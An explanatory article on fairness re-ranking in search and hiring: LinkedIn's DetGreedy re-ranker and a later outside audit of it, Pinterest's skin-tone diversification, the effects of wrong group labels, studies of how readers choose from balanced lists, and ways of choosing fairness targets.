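LinkedIn tested DetGreedy on half of its recruiter-search users in 2018. Far more searches showed men and women in proportion, and recruiters sent about as many messages as before, so the company extended it to everyone. An outside audit in 2025 found lists much further from proportional than LinkedIn had reported, with too few women on the first page. LinkedIn's later statements don't make clear whether DetGreedy still runs.

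### The 2018 system

LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search hundreds of millions of profiles and message the people they find. Recruiter is part of a business that brought in about 65% of LinkedIn's revenue (Geyik, Guo and colleagues, 2018, *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn*), so a re-ranker that deterred recruiters would have been expensive.

Ranking people by score could favor men even when women were equally qualified. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021) reported that LinkedIn's matching algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. Men often pursue new jobs more aggressively, so the system referred more men than women. LinkedIn built a second program to counteract this.

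The re-ranker that Geyik and colleagues describe works in three steps:

1. The search engine finds everyone who matches the recruiter's criteria and counts them by inferred gender. Their shares become the target for that search.
2. One model scores the matching candidates. DetGreedy re-ranks them, and the top part of the list moves on.
3. Another model scores the remaining candidates again. DetGreedy re-ranks them toward the same target, and the recruiter sees the result page by page.

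In a report on workplace language, LinkedIn explained that it infers gender from first names and counts only men and women.

Re-ranking after each of the two models keeps the second re-ranker from running out of candidates from a group. Suppose 30% of the matching candidates are women, but the first model selects 200 people by score alone and only 30 of them are women. With a 30% target, the second re-ranker would place all 30 women by position 100 and have none left for the second half of the list.

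LinkedIn chose DetGreedy partly because it was simple to build. Testing several algorithms at once would have split the users into smaller samples and made differences harder to detect. DetGreedy had also kept the most accuracy in the simulations. It meets every floor when there are only two groups, so LinkedIn didn't need DetConstSort's broader guarantee.

The engineers preferred re-ranking to retraining for similar practical reasons. A separate re-ranking step works with any scoring model and can run after other filters, such as one that removes people who already work at the recruiter's company. Geyik and colleagues call it a "fail-safe" that can be used alongside efforts to reduce bias in the data or the model.

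### Three weeks on half of the users

The live test ran for three weeks with hundreds of thousands of users. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the rest saw candidates in score order.

| Measure | Score order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent | baseline | within 1%, not significant |
| Messages accepted | baseline | within 1%, not significant |

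A search counted as representative if every prefix met the floor for both genders. A group with a 30% target would hold about 23 of the top 100 places at a skew of −0.259 and almost 30 at −0.011. Geyik and colleagues report similar improvements for the top 25 and top 50.

The gain in balance mainly confirms that the software worked, because DetGreedy enforces the same floors that define a representative search, and the test used the same inferred genders as the re-ranker. Geyik and colleagues do not explain why up to 5% of searches still missed a floor, but an obvious possible cause is that those searches ran out of candidates of one gender.

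The message counts are more informative because the algorithm doesn't guarantee them. There was no measurable drop in how many people recruiters wrote to or in how often candidates replied. Recruiters could have written to fewer people if they disliked the new lists, and candidates could have replied less often if they were weaker matches.

However, the published results include only the total number of messages, so they do not show whether women received more of them. The total could stay the same whether messages shifted from men to women or recruiters kept contacting the same people. The results also leave out interviews and hires, although the scoring models aimed to predict successful hires. Three weeks would have been too short to observe many hires anyway.

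The test did not measure exposure either. Suppose 30% of the matching candidates are women and the men all score higher. DetGreedy then places women at positions 4, 7, 10, 14, 17, 20 and 24 of the first page. Every prefix contains at least the required minimum number of women, so the search counts as representative, but women receive only 24.5% of the page's exposure under the standard attention curve.

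LinkedIn then released the re-ranker to all Recruiter users worldwide. *LinkedIn launches gender diversity insights in products* (2018), an article in the trade magazine Recruiter, described the change that November, along with new tools that showed employers the gender balance of different talent pools.

### An audit from outside

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) carried out what they believe is the first independent study of the system, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They ran 78 different searches between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates.

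Forty of the searches used plain job titles, such as "software developer", in the New York area, and the researchers recorded the first 200 results of each. A language model drafted the other 38, which were more detailed, from real job advertisements, and the researchers narrowed them until they could collect every result. They repeated most searches on five consecutive days.

The researchers inferred gender from first names, using US Social Security records and two commercial services. This left 2.3% of candidates without a label. Two of the researchers also labeled 5,700 profiles by hand, and those labels matched the inferred ones 95% of the time.

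In nearly every detailed search, women's share of the first 25 places was below their share of the full list. The charts of individual searches show little difference after about position 75. Behzad and colleagues also estimated the average MinSkew at four page breaks from 328 observations of 72 searches, using a statistical model that allowed for repeated observations of the same search.

| Places counted | Average MinSkew | 95% confidence interval | Worst-off group's share, relative to target |
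|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | −0.418 to −0.302 | 70% |
| 50 | −0.278 | −0.338 to −0.217 | 76% |
| 75 | −0.247 | −0.309 to −0.185 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.213 | −0.273 to −0.152 | 81% |

All four averages are significantly below LinkedIn's −0.011. The figure for 100 places is much closer to the −0.259 LinkedIn had measured without re-ranking. For a group with a 30% target, the 100-place figure means about 24 of the 100 places instead of 30.

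Women also dropped out of the top results more often than men. Behzad and colleagues define a group's churn as the share of its members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day. Over the following four days, women's churn was about 7 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and 4 points higher in the top 50. There was no significant difference in the top 75 or top 100.

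In the job-title searches, 81% of the women and 73% of the men in the top 25 were no longer there four days later. An outsider cannot tell whether they had found jobs or the algorithm had moved them down. Either way, a recruiter who repeats a search later in the week is less likely to find the same women on the first page than the same men.

### Rounding, chance and missing profiles

The comparison with −0.011 is too strict for short lists. A 30% target calls for 7.5 women on a first page of 25 candidates. With seven women, the skew for women is ln(7/7.5) = −0.069. With eight, there are 17 men instead of 17.5, so the skew for men is ln(17/17.5) = −0.029. The best possible MinSkew for the page is therefore about −0.03, which is still below −0.011. A list of 100 can include exactly 30 women, so its MinSkew can be zero.

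Behzad and colleagues correct for this by calculating how much skew whole numbers make unavoidable for each group:

$$\min\left(\left|\ln\frac{\lfloor p_g k \rfloor}{p_g k}\right|,\ \left|\ln\frac{\lceil p_g k \rceil}{p_g k}\right|\right)$$

They subtract this amount from the size of the observed skew and keep the sign. For women in the example, the amount is 0.065, the skew when the page has eight women. If the page had five, their skew would be −0.405 before the correction and −0.341 after it.

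The researchers applied the correction to 12 detailed searches in which fewer than 1% of the profiles were hidden. Women's skew near the top remained well below −0.011. The sample is narrow, because all but one of the searches were for jobs in software, data, artificial intelligence or app design. The significance test covered many more searches but, as described, used uncorrected values.

Chance also pushes MinSkew below zero, because MinSkew is always the skew of the worse-off group. If a large pool is 30% women and the order is random, MinSkew averages about −0.22 for the top 25 and −0.10 for the top 100. A negative average therefore doesn't show that a ranking favors men. Comparing each gender's skew with its skew under a random order is more informative, and Behzad and colleagues provide the figures.

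| Average skew | Top 25 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, job-title searches | −0.253 | −0.111 | −0.104 |
| Men, job-title searches | +0.012 | −0.060 | −0.046 |
| Women, detailed searches | −0.144 | −0.095 | −0.090 |
| Men, detailed searches | +0.040 | −0.006 | +0.002 |
| Women, random order | −0.105 | −0.089 | −0.072 |
| Men, random order | −0.064 | −0.063 | −0.037 |

In the top 25, women do worse than they would in a random order, and men do better. By the top 50, women's skew is close to the random figure. The table supports the finding about the first page, although results varied widely between searches.

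The near parity further down is weaker evidence that LinkedIn still balances its lists. Behzad and colleagues infer from the shrinking gaps that the company probably uses some form of re-ranking by group. But in any ranking, a group's cumulative share must approach its share of the full list near the end. One of the searches returned only 111 people. If 33 of them were women and every man ranked above every woman, the top 100 would still be 22% women, less than 8 percentage points below their share of the full list.

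The averages also fit poorly with near parity after position 75. In the detailed searches, women's share was 4.6 points below target in the top 25 and 5.3 points below in the top 100. For men, the shortfalls were 1.1 and 2.2 points. Both genders can fall short at once only if some places go to people without a gender label. This lowers the skew for both genders by roughly 0.06 on average. It therefore explains part of the difference from LinkedIn's own figures, but not the gap between women and men.

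With a 30% target for women, DetGreedy can leave them out of the first three places, but it would put at least seven in the top 25 and 30 in the top 100. With the same target and gender labels, DetGreedy could not produce a top 100 that was six women short.

However, the auditors may have used a different target from LinkedIn's. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, because the full version requires a company contract. Recruiter Lite hides the details of anyone more than three connections away from the account holder. LinkedIn's 2018 target included everyone who matched the search, so a list could be balanced overall while its visible part was not. Behzad and colleagues reply that a Recruiter Lite user can't contact the hidden people, so they don't help balance the list in practice. Hidden profiles also explain little about the 12 searches that had almost none.

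It is also unclear whether Recruiter Lite uses the same re-ranking as the full product. The audit is good evidence that women were under-represented on the first page for this account and these searches, but weaker evidence about what recruiters with the full version see. It cannot show whether DetGreedy had failed, changed or been switched off.

### Does LinkedIn still use DetGreedy?

In 2022, LinkedIn's *Improve Gender Representation in Your Candidate Pools with These Diversity Features* stated that the company had always done its best to provide representative results in Recruiter. The post introduced Diversity Nudges, which alert recruiters when a search returns an uneven mix of men and women and suggest ways to broaden it. Fortune (2022) reported on the launch. Nudges can lead to a change in who matches the search, which DetGreedy cannot do because it only reorders existing matches.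 Behzad and colleagues did not see any nudges during their audit.

A year later, in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) took a different approach, separating equal treatment, which they expect of every AI model, from product equity, which covers deliberate efforts to improve outcomes for particular groups. For models that rank people, including those in Recruiter, equal treatment means predictive parity. People with the same score should be equally likely to have a good outcome, whatever their group.

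Predictive parity sets no target for places or exposure. If women's scores are accurate but lower on average, women can all rank near the bottom. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that this can preserve existing inequality, and they treat representative re-ranking as a product-equity measure that can be added to predictive parity. They call LinkedIn's gender-balanced search "prior work" and do not say whether it was still running.

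They also describe the idea differently. In their example, a search returns 80 men and 20 women over five pages, and re-ranking puts 16 men and 4 women on every page. This rule would allow the four women on each page to appear at the bottom, whereas DetGreedy balances every prefix. Behzad and colleagues did notice dips and peaks in skew around page breaks, which they could not explain. But balancing by page would bring the skew close to zero at positions 25, 50 and 75, where the audit found large negative averages.

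The 2023 case study shows how correcting scores differs from steering rankings toward a target. LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" feature recommends profiles similar to the one on the screen. Among people with the same score, women had better actual outcomes than men, so the model was underrating them. Adding general profile data to the model barely reduced the gap. Recalibrating the scores separately for men and women cut it from 13.3% to zero in offline tests.

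In a live test, this correction raised clicks and other actions on recommended profiles by 2%. The team also checked how the women who gained visibility were affected:

| Women's responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connection requests accepted | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| Messages answered | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| Unwanted requests reported, per 100,000 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

These figures address whether greater visibility leads to useful contact or just more unwanted messages, which the 2018 test left open. They are rough estimates because the same woman could appear with a corrected score to one viewer and an uncorrected score to another.

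The audit's description of LinkedIn's system relies on the company's publications and dates the use of DetGreedy to 2019. Public evidence therefore shows that LinkedIn introduced DetGreedy for all Recruiter users, but not that LinkedIn was still using it in 2025 or 2026.

### Pinterest's move away from strict alternation

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, introduced a simpler greedy re-ranker for a different purpose, to include people with a variety of skin tones in fashion and beauty results (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023, *Representation Online Matters*). A computer vision model grouped the images, not the users, into four ranges of skin tone.

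The method, called round-robin, sorts the images into one list per skin tone and takes the best remaining image from each list in turn. This amounts to a target of 25% for each group. Images that have no detected skin tone or score below a set threshold keep their original positions. When one group runs out, the method can skip it or merge the remaining lists.

Pinterest measured diversity as the share of searches whose top ten included all four skin tones, ignoring images without a skin tone. The live tests compared round-robin with ordinary ranking.

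| Part of Pinterest | Test period | Change in diversity measure | User engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 5 weeks, October 2020 | +250% | Higher |
| Related products | 10 weeks, September to November 2020 | +270% | No significant change |
| First page for new users | 4 weeks, September 2021 | +650% | No significant change |

Silva and colleagues do not give the starting levels, but the measure cannot exceed 100%, so an increase of 250% means that at most 29% of the searches had included all four skin tones before. For new users' first pages, the starting share was at most 13%.

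The measure is less strict than requiring a minimum for each group at every prefix. A top ten with seven images of one skin tone and one of each of the other three counts as fully diverse, even if those three come last. The results show that more groups appeared near the top, but not that each group received an equal share of exposure.

Round-robin ignores how much relevance a switch gives up, and it becomes unwieldy when a service wants to balance several attributes at once. Pinterest therefore replaced it with a determinantal point process, a method that rewards high scores and penalizes similar items. For a set of images Y, it tries to maximize

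$$2\theta \sum_{i \in Y} u_i + \ln \det(S_Y)$$

where u_i is an image's score, S_Y is a table of the similarities between the chosen images, and θ (theta) sets the weight on scores. For two images with a similarity of 0.1, the second term is −0.01. At a similarity of 0.9, it is −1.66, so the second image needs a much higher score to be worth including. Finding the best set is too slow, so Pinterest builds the list greedily, adding the image that raises the total most.

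When this method replaced round-robin for related products in spring 2022, the diversity measure fell slightly. The share of users who made a purchase rose by 1.3%, and clicks and saves rose by more than 5%. Round-robin had not reduced engagement compared with ordinary ranking, but the new method, which also considers scores, did better. It has no fixed target for each group, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum as LinkedIn's floors do.

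Pinterest also changed the earlier step that selects candidates for ranking, for the same reason that LinkedIn re-ranked after both of its models. Fetching a larger and more varied set of images raised the diversity measure on new users' first pages by another 63%. For related products, a similar change made the candidate sets 8% more diverse but improved the final lists by only about 1%. Silva and colleagues concluded that the ranking step needed further tuning to use the extra variety.

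## Do wrong group labels or biased readers undo the balance?

Wrong group labels can erase the balance, especially near the top of the list, even while the re-ranker's own figures look perfect. LinkedIn's re-ranker relied on gender inferred from first names. Moving a group up the list usually leads readers to choose more of its members, but for some jobs readers' preferences persist however the list is ordered. LinkedIn's published test did not show which candidates recruiters contacted.

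### How one wrong label in ten can empty a group's places

In the earlier example, groups A and B each have 800 candidates. Scores fall in steps of 0.001, from 1.000 in A and from 0.900 in B, and the target is 50/50. If one label in ten is wrong in each group, at every level of score, the data list 80 members of A as B and 80 members of B as A. These errors cancel in the totals, so the pool still appears half A and half B.

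DetGreedy fills B's places with the highest-scoring candidates labeled B. Ten members of A who are mislabeled as B score above 0.900, higher than anyone who is really in B, so they take the first ten of B's places.

| List length | Places labeled B | Places B really holds | B's real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 | 36 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 482 | 48% |

When skew is measured with the same labels the re-ranker used, it is zero in all three lists. In the list of 100, B has about 49% of the exposure according to the labels, but its real share is about 30%. The problem doesn't show up in the accuracy figures either. With the label errors, balancing even reduces the list's total score by less, 1.8% instead of 2.6%, because more of A's high scorers keep their places.

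Wrong group labels do the most damage when one group scores lower, which is also when re-ranking matters most. If both groups had the same scores, these errors would do no harm on average, because the mislabeled candidates would rank no higher than anyone else.

Small groups are especially vulnerable to labeling errors. In a pool of 900 majority and 100 minority candidates with a 10% error rate, 90 majority candidates are wrongly labeled as minority and 90 minority candidates are correctly labeled, so half of those with the minority label don't belong to the minority.

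Gender is easier to infer from a name than race, and some gender labels are much more accurate than this. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) inferred gender from first names at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, using data from about 600,000 people who had stated their gender. The method scored 99.25 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false labels, though it gave no label in 5.5% of cases.

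### Inferred labels on real lists

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson ran LinkedIn's DetConstSort on demographic labels from real inference tools. They used public lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians, and grouped people by gender and race combined. The lists included each person's stated gender, and crowd workers judged race from photos. Three tools infer race from a name, one infers gender from a name, and one infers both from a photo. In tests on other data, the tools tended to label minorities as White, and the photo tool tended to label women as men.

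Re-ranking the chess list with inferred labels produced much less balance than re-ranking it with the reference labels. Labels from one pair of tools left the list less balanced than the original order by rating. The pair's race tool had labeled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. Men who were actually Hispanic ended up with a smaller share than in the original order. The same pair also labeled eight Asian men as women, and they took places meant for women. NDCG barely changed whether or not balance improved, so it didn't reveal the problem.

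The founders' list was already fairly balanced, but the tools still caused errors. All five people the tools labeled as Hispanic men were White or Asian. One tool missed three high-ranking Black men, so DetConstSort moved two low-ranking Black men close to the top. As a result, Black men became over-represented.

Among the equestrians, the overall figures were close to those for the reference labels. But re-ranking put Hispanic men at a disadvantage that they did not have in the original order.

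Some of these groups are so small that one or two labeling errors can decide how they fare, and another list could show a different pattern. The equestrian list, for example, had only seven Asian men. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels in a fair re-ranker unless the labels are extremely accurate.

Their simulations agree with the worked example. All groups had equally good candidates. NDKL stayed low even with very inaccurate labels when the targets were close to equal. With more uneven targets, poor labels sometimes made the re-ranked list less balanced than the original.

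### Using probabilities instead of labels

Many inference tools can give a probability as well as a label. Suppose ten candidates each have a 70% chance of being women. Labeling each candidate with the more likely group gives ten women, but the expected number is seven.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, put the expected number into the limits. They look for the highest-value list in which, for every group g and length k,

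$$\sum_{i \text{ in top } k} P_{ig} \;\le\; U_g(k)\,(1 + a_k)$$

Here P_ig is the probability that candidate i belongs to group g, U_g(k) is the most members the group may have in the top k, and a_k is an allowance that shrinks further down the list. Without the allowance, sometimes every list that meets the strict limit has a value of zero, even though a valuable list would probably come close to meeting the real limit.

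The guarantee is that, with high probability, no group exceeds its limit by more than a fraction that shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The list also has at least as much value as any list that meets a somewhat stricter version of the same guarantee. Finding the exact best list is NP-hard, so the paper adds a faster algorithm with slightly weaker guarantees. This algorithm solves a linear program and then rounds the result to a single ranking.

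No method can do much better, because the labels are uncertain. If everyone in the pool has a 50% chance of belonging to B, the number from B in the top 100 will typically differ from 50 by about five, whatever the order. The top two people have a 50% chance of belonging to the same group.

However, the constants in the formula make the guarantee meaningless for short lists. With two groups, a limit of 50% and a 10% risk of failure, the formula allows each group more than 300 members on a page of 25. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's experiments used a much smaller allowance, about 1% at the end of such a page, which the proof does not cover.

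The experiments ranked 25 items from pools of up to 500 and scored each list from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal numbers from every group at each checkpoint. The middle column covers three methods that used the most likely group label: DetGreedy, the greedy method of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, and the linear program of Singh and Joachims.

| Data | Most likely label | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
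| Simulated, with more errors in the minority's labels | at most 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Google images of people at work | at most 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Chess players, by gender and race | about 0.61 | 0.67 |

On the simulated data, ranking by score alone reached 0.75, so the three ordinary methods made the balance worse. On the chess data, every method did better than ranking by score alone, unlike in the earlier study of the same players. The two studies had different targets, and the later one used only two racial categories.

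The theory assumes that the probabilities are correct and that errors are independent from person to person. The chess probabilities were far off. Of the players estimated to have more than a 75% chance of being non-White men, only 31% were labeled that way in the data. The method still helped, which suggests it can tolerate some error.

Using group probabilities would not fix the worked example if they came from the overall error rate. Everyone labeled B would then have a 90% chance of belonging to B, and everyone labeled A a 10% chance. The expected number of B members in the first 20 places would be ten, which matches the target, but the actual number is zero. The probabilities have to be right among the top scorers, not just across the whole pool.

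Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, address this problem for measuring balance. The simplest version of their approach corrects the labeled share with two error rates:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{labeled share} - f}{h - f}$$

where h is the fraction of the group's members that the tool recognizes, and f is the fraction of outsiders it wrongly includes. If h is 90%, f is 10% and the tool labels 26% of a list as women, the corrected share is 20%. To estimate the error rates, the method runs the same search on a separate collection with known labels and looks at the top results there. It therefore uses the tool's error rates for that search, which can differ from its overall ones.

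They tested a more elaborate version on Wikipedia articles, using 97 queries and a labeled collection of 10,000. Compared with counting predicted labels, it reduced the average error in a divergence measure similar to NDKL from 0.068 to 0.037 for gender and from 0.212 to 0.132 for location. With only two groups, the improvement was not statistically significant. A service could use the method to detect that its lists are less balanced than the labels suggest, but the method does not re-rank them.

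### Do people choose evenly from a balanced list?

Even with perfect labels, readers may favor one group. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked more than 4,900 crowd workers to recommend candidates to a friend. Each participant saw eight fictional profiles for one of 14 jobs and ranked their top four. The researchers assigned male and female names at random, so a consistent difference in choices had to come from gender. The lists were 25%, 50% or 75% women, and about 100 participants saw each combination of job and gender mix.

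In ten of the 14 jobs, choices from the balanced list did not differ detectably from chance. Women made up 50% of the chosen plumbers and 53% of the chosen software engineers, although they hold 3.5% and 19.3% of those jobs. With samples this small, the study would usually miss a preference of two or three percentage points.

The other four jobs showed a preference:

| Job | Women among those chosen from a balanced list |
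|---|---|
| Obstetrician-gynecologist | 60% |
| Nanny | 58% |
| Urologist | 47% |
| Dermatologist | 45% |

Of the 100 participants choosing obstetrician-gynecologists, 16 each picked four women, compared with the 1.4 participants expected by chance. Changing the mix of the list did not remove the preference for women in this job or for nannies, and the preference came mainly from female participants. Participants' first choices alone showed no significant preference in any of the four jobs.

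Peng and colleagues put the profiles in random order, so they tested a group's share of places rather than its position. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested the order. It used three sets of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each set had seven men and three women, with the women mostly near the bottom. The 1,079 participants each chose four workers for three jobs, from lists in TaskRabbit's order, random order or an order attributed to DetGreedy with a 42% target for women.

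The table shows women's share of the choices.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: re-ranked | All four: TaskRabbit | All four: random | All four: re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

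Re-ranking raised women's share of first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four choices by only 3 to 5. The effect would therefore be much larger for an employer who hires one person than for one who interviews four. Ordering candidates randomly produced a good part of the gain, because TaskRabbit had ranked women so low.

The re-ranked lists put women at positions 2, 4 and 6, which gives them 31.2% of the exposure on the standard attention curve. Given these scores, DetGreedy's published rules would put them at positions 3, 5 and 8, for 26.5% of the exposure. The experiment therefore tested a stronger correction than DetGreedy would have made.

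The effect also depended on the candidates. In one set, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and re-ranking only raised their share of all four choices for moving jobs from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another, the women's profiles were similar to the men's but ranked at the bottom, and their share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In the third set, the women had strong records and participants already chose them often. Their share for event staffing fell slightly, from 49.2% to 46.9%.

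Participants were less likely to choose women for moving jobs than for event staffing, even after controlling for rank and experience. When the researchers swapped the genders so that each list had three men, the men received 30.9% of the choices for moving after re-ranking, compared with 28.5% for women in the same positions.

Both experiments used crowd workers who were not making real hires. In the TaskRabbit study, participants could see all ten candidates without scrolling, so order could matter more in longer lists.

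### Recruiters and screening models

Newer evidence comes from Kaya and Bogers, who analyzed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025, with more than 1.3 million contacts. An AI system suggested 100 candidates for each job, whom recruiters could use or skip. The system did not re-rank candidates to balance gender, and recruiters could not see names, photos or gender in the search results.

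The researchers divided the rate at which women in the database were suggested or contacted by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

| Candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top AI suggestions, all jobs | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the AI suggestions | 0.79 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Contacted in later searches, after using the suggestions | 0.88 |

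These recruiters narrowed the gender gap. But they chose when to use the suggestions, often based on how hard the job seemed, so differences between jobs may explain part of the pattern. The ratios also compare all available women with all available men, regardless of occupation.

The crowd workers preferred female nannies, but recruiters on Jobindex contacted men in childcare at a higher rate than women. Women made up 63.7% of the childcare résumés there.

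The reader can also be software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen language models as résumé screeners. Ten were more likely to approve women than men, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. Two showed no measurable gap, and only the older GPT-3.5-turbo favored men. A gender-balanced list could therefore produce a shortlist with slightly more women than men.

### Balanced documents for a language model

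Many language models answer questions from documents that a search system retrieves, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A re-ranker can change which documents the model sees and in what order. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) tested this with 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women, from 48 fields.

The questions asked for up to five role models or leading figures in a field. For each question, the system retrieved 50 biographies and passed five to GPT-4o mini, a small model, which had to cite its sources. Tikoo compared four ways of choosing the five, with 80 trials each:

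- Standard ranking used relevance alone.
- Random ranking favored relevant documents but varied the order.
- The forced-count method built the list greedily so that about half the documents were about women.
- The exposure method tracked women's share of exposure as it filled the list, and adjusted the chance of choosing a woman next.

| Method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of cited sources | People correctly cited |
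|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced count | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The forced count nearly tripled women's share of cited sources without reducing the share of people correctly cited. Women's exposure stayed well below half because the method balanced places rather than exposure. In at least one forced-count trial in the published figures, women had no exposure, possibly because none of the 50 retrieved biographies were of women.

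Tracking exposure brought women's share of it close to half, but women made up 63% of the cited sources, and far fewer people were correctly cited. The random selection may have caused some of that drop, since random ranking without balancing also scored lower than standard ranking.

The results show that the choice of documents affects whom the model names. They don't show whether the order of the documents matters, because a model that receives five biographies and may name five people can use them all. To separate the two effects, a test would need to keep the same five documents and change only their order, or ask for fewer names than there are documents.

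## How should the target be chosen, and is it lawful to enforce it?

A re-ranker will enforce any target it is given, and plausible targets for the same search can differ by a factor of two. Choosing a target means deciding which people have an equal claim to be seen. When the list contains job candidates, the choice also raises legal questions. In the United States, ordering candidates by race or sex has become much riskier since 2025, although the Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary affirmative action still stand. EU law permits some preferences for an under-represented sex, but an automatic re-ranker may not meet the conditions. These employment rules don't apply to a shop that balances brands or a film service that balances genres.

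### Four targets for one search

Suppose a job site has 10,000 members, 40% of them in group B. A recruiter's search matches 1,000 members, 750 from group A and 250 from group B. A careful review would find that 300 of the matches from A and 150 of those from B can do the job. The recruiter looks at the top 100, and within each group the scores rank the qualified people first.

| Target | B's share | Places for B | Qualified members of A shown | Qualified members of B shown |
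|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Share of all members | 40% | 40 | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Share of everyone who matches | 25% | 25 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| In proportion to merit | 33.3% | 33 | 22.3% | 22.0% |

Equal shares ignore group size. With ten groups, one that supplies 1% of the matches would still have a target of 10% of the list. Using each group's share of all members reflects group size but sets the same target for every job. LinkedIn uses each group's share of everyone who matches the search, so the target changes with the search, but it also counts unqualified matches.

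The merit target comes from the rule, described earlier, that a group's average exposure per member should be proportional to its average relevance. The group's share of the total is then

$$p_g = \frac{n_g\,\bar r_g}{\sum_h n_h\,\bar r_h}$$

where n_g is the number of matches from the group and r̄_g is their average score. If the scores are accurate probabilities of being qualified, they average 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. B's target is then 150 out of 450, which is its true share of the qualified people.

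In this example, only the merit target gives qualified members of both groups the same chance of being shown, apart from rounding. It is also the only target that lists all 450 qualified people before anyone unqualified. With a 25% target, the list runs out of qualified members of A at position 400, when 50 qualified members of B are not yet listed. With a 50% target, it runs out of qualified members of B at position 300.

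However, any bias in the scores also biases the merit target. If the model gives members of B half the scores they deserve, B's target falls from 33.3% to 20%, while its share of the matches stays at 25%.

### Does matching a search make someone qualified?

Geyik and colleagues link two of these targets to standard definitions of fairness. Equal opportunity requires qualified people in every group to have the same chance of a good outcome, which here means appearing among the top results:

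$$P(\text{shown} \mid \text{group } g,\ \text{qualified}) \text{ is the same for every } g$$

They then treat everyone who matches the search as qualified. If N_g people from group g match and the list shows n_g of them, equal opportunity requires n_g / N_g to be the same for every group. The ratios are equal exactly when each group's share of the list equals its share of the matches.

Demographic parity drops the requirement that candidates be qualified, so N_g counts all candidates in group g and the target becomes the group's population share. Geyik and colleagues point out that this would require the same gender mix in the results for every job.

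Geyik and colleagues call the first mapping rough. In the example, a 25% target gives everyone who matches the same chance of being shown, but a qualified member of A has a 25.0% chance and a qualified member of B only 16.7%. They also claim that their target satisfies equalized odds, a stricter rule that also requires unqualified people to have equal chances across groups. This holds only because their assumption leaves no unqualified people in the pool.

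One defense of the assumption is that the filters set a minimum standard and the scores rank people above it. This works only if the filters set the right minimum for both groups. Suppose this search requires unbroken employment and excludes another 100 qualified members, 20 from A and 80 from B, many of whom took time off to raise children. B's share of all qualified people is then 230 out of 550, or 41.8%. A re-ranker cannot show the 80 excluded members of B, and its target doesn't account for them.

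Using better evidence of who is qualified is difficult. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, warn against treating hiring data as the truth about ability. The records may show who received an offer, who stayed in a job or whom an assessor liked, and these can identify different people as qualified. Fabris and colleagues are particularly concerned about fairness measures that depend on such records, including equal opportunity.

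The share of matches is therefore a reasonable target when the filters are more reliable than the scores and work equally well for every group. A service could test the filters by reviewing some of the people they exclude.

### Fitting exposure to what providers need

All four targets assume that exposure is worth the same to everyone. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that this is wrong for online sellers. A new brand may want to be seen as soon as possible, while an established one may care mainly about sales. Their method gives each seller a value v_e for a view and v_b for a purchase, so that the seller's total gain is

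$$G_g = \sum_{i \in g} E_i\,(v_e + r_i\,v_b)$$

where E_i is the exposure of item i and r_i is the chance that someone who sees it will buy it. A ranking is fair if every seller receives the same fraction of y_g, the gain that seller expects.

Counting only views and setting y_g to the total relevance of the seller's items gives the merit rule above. (The paper uses average relevance, which works only if every seller has the same number of items.)

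The formula can give less exposure to the seller who values it more. Suppose a new brand and an established one each have a 10% chance of a sale per view, and both value a sale at 100. The new brand values the view itself at 20 and the established one at 2. A unit of exposure is then worth 30 to the new brand and 12 to the established one, so equal expected gains require giving the new brand only 28.6% of the exposure. Both sellers therefore have a reason to understate what a view is worth to them.

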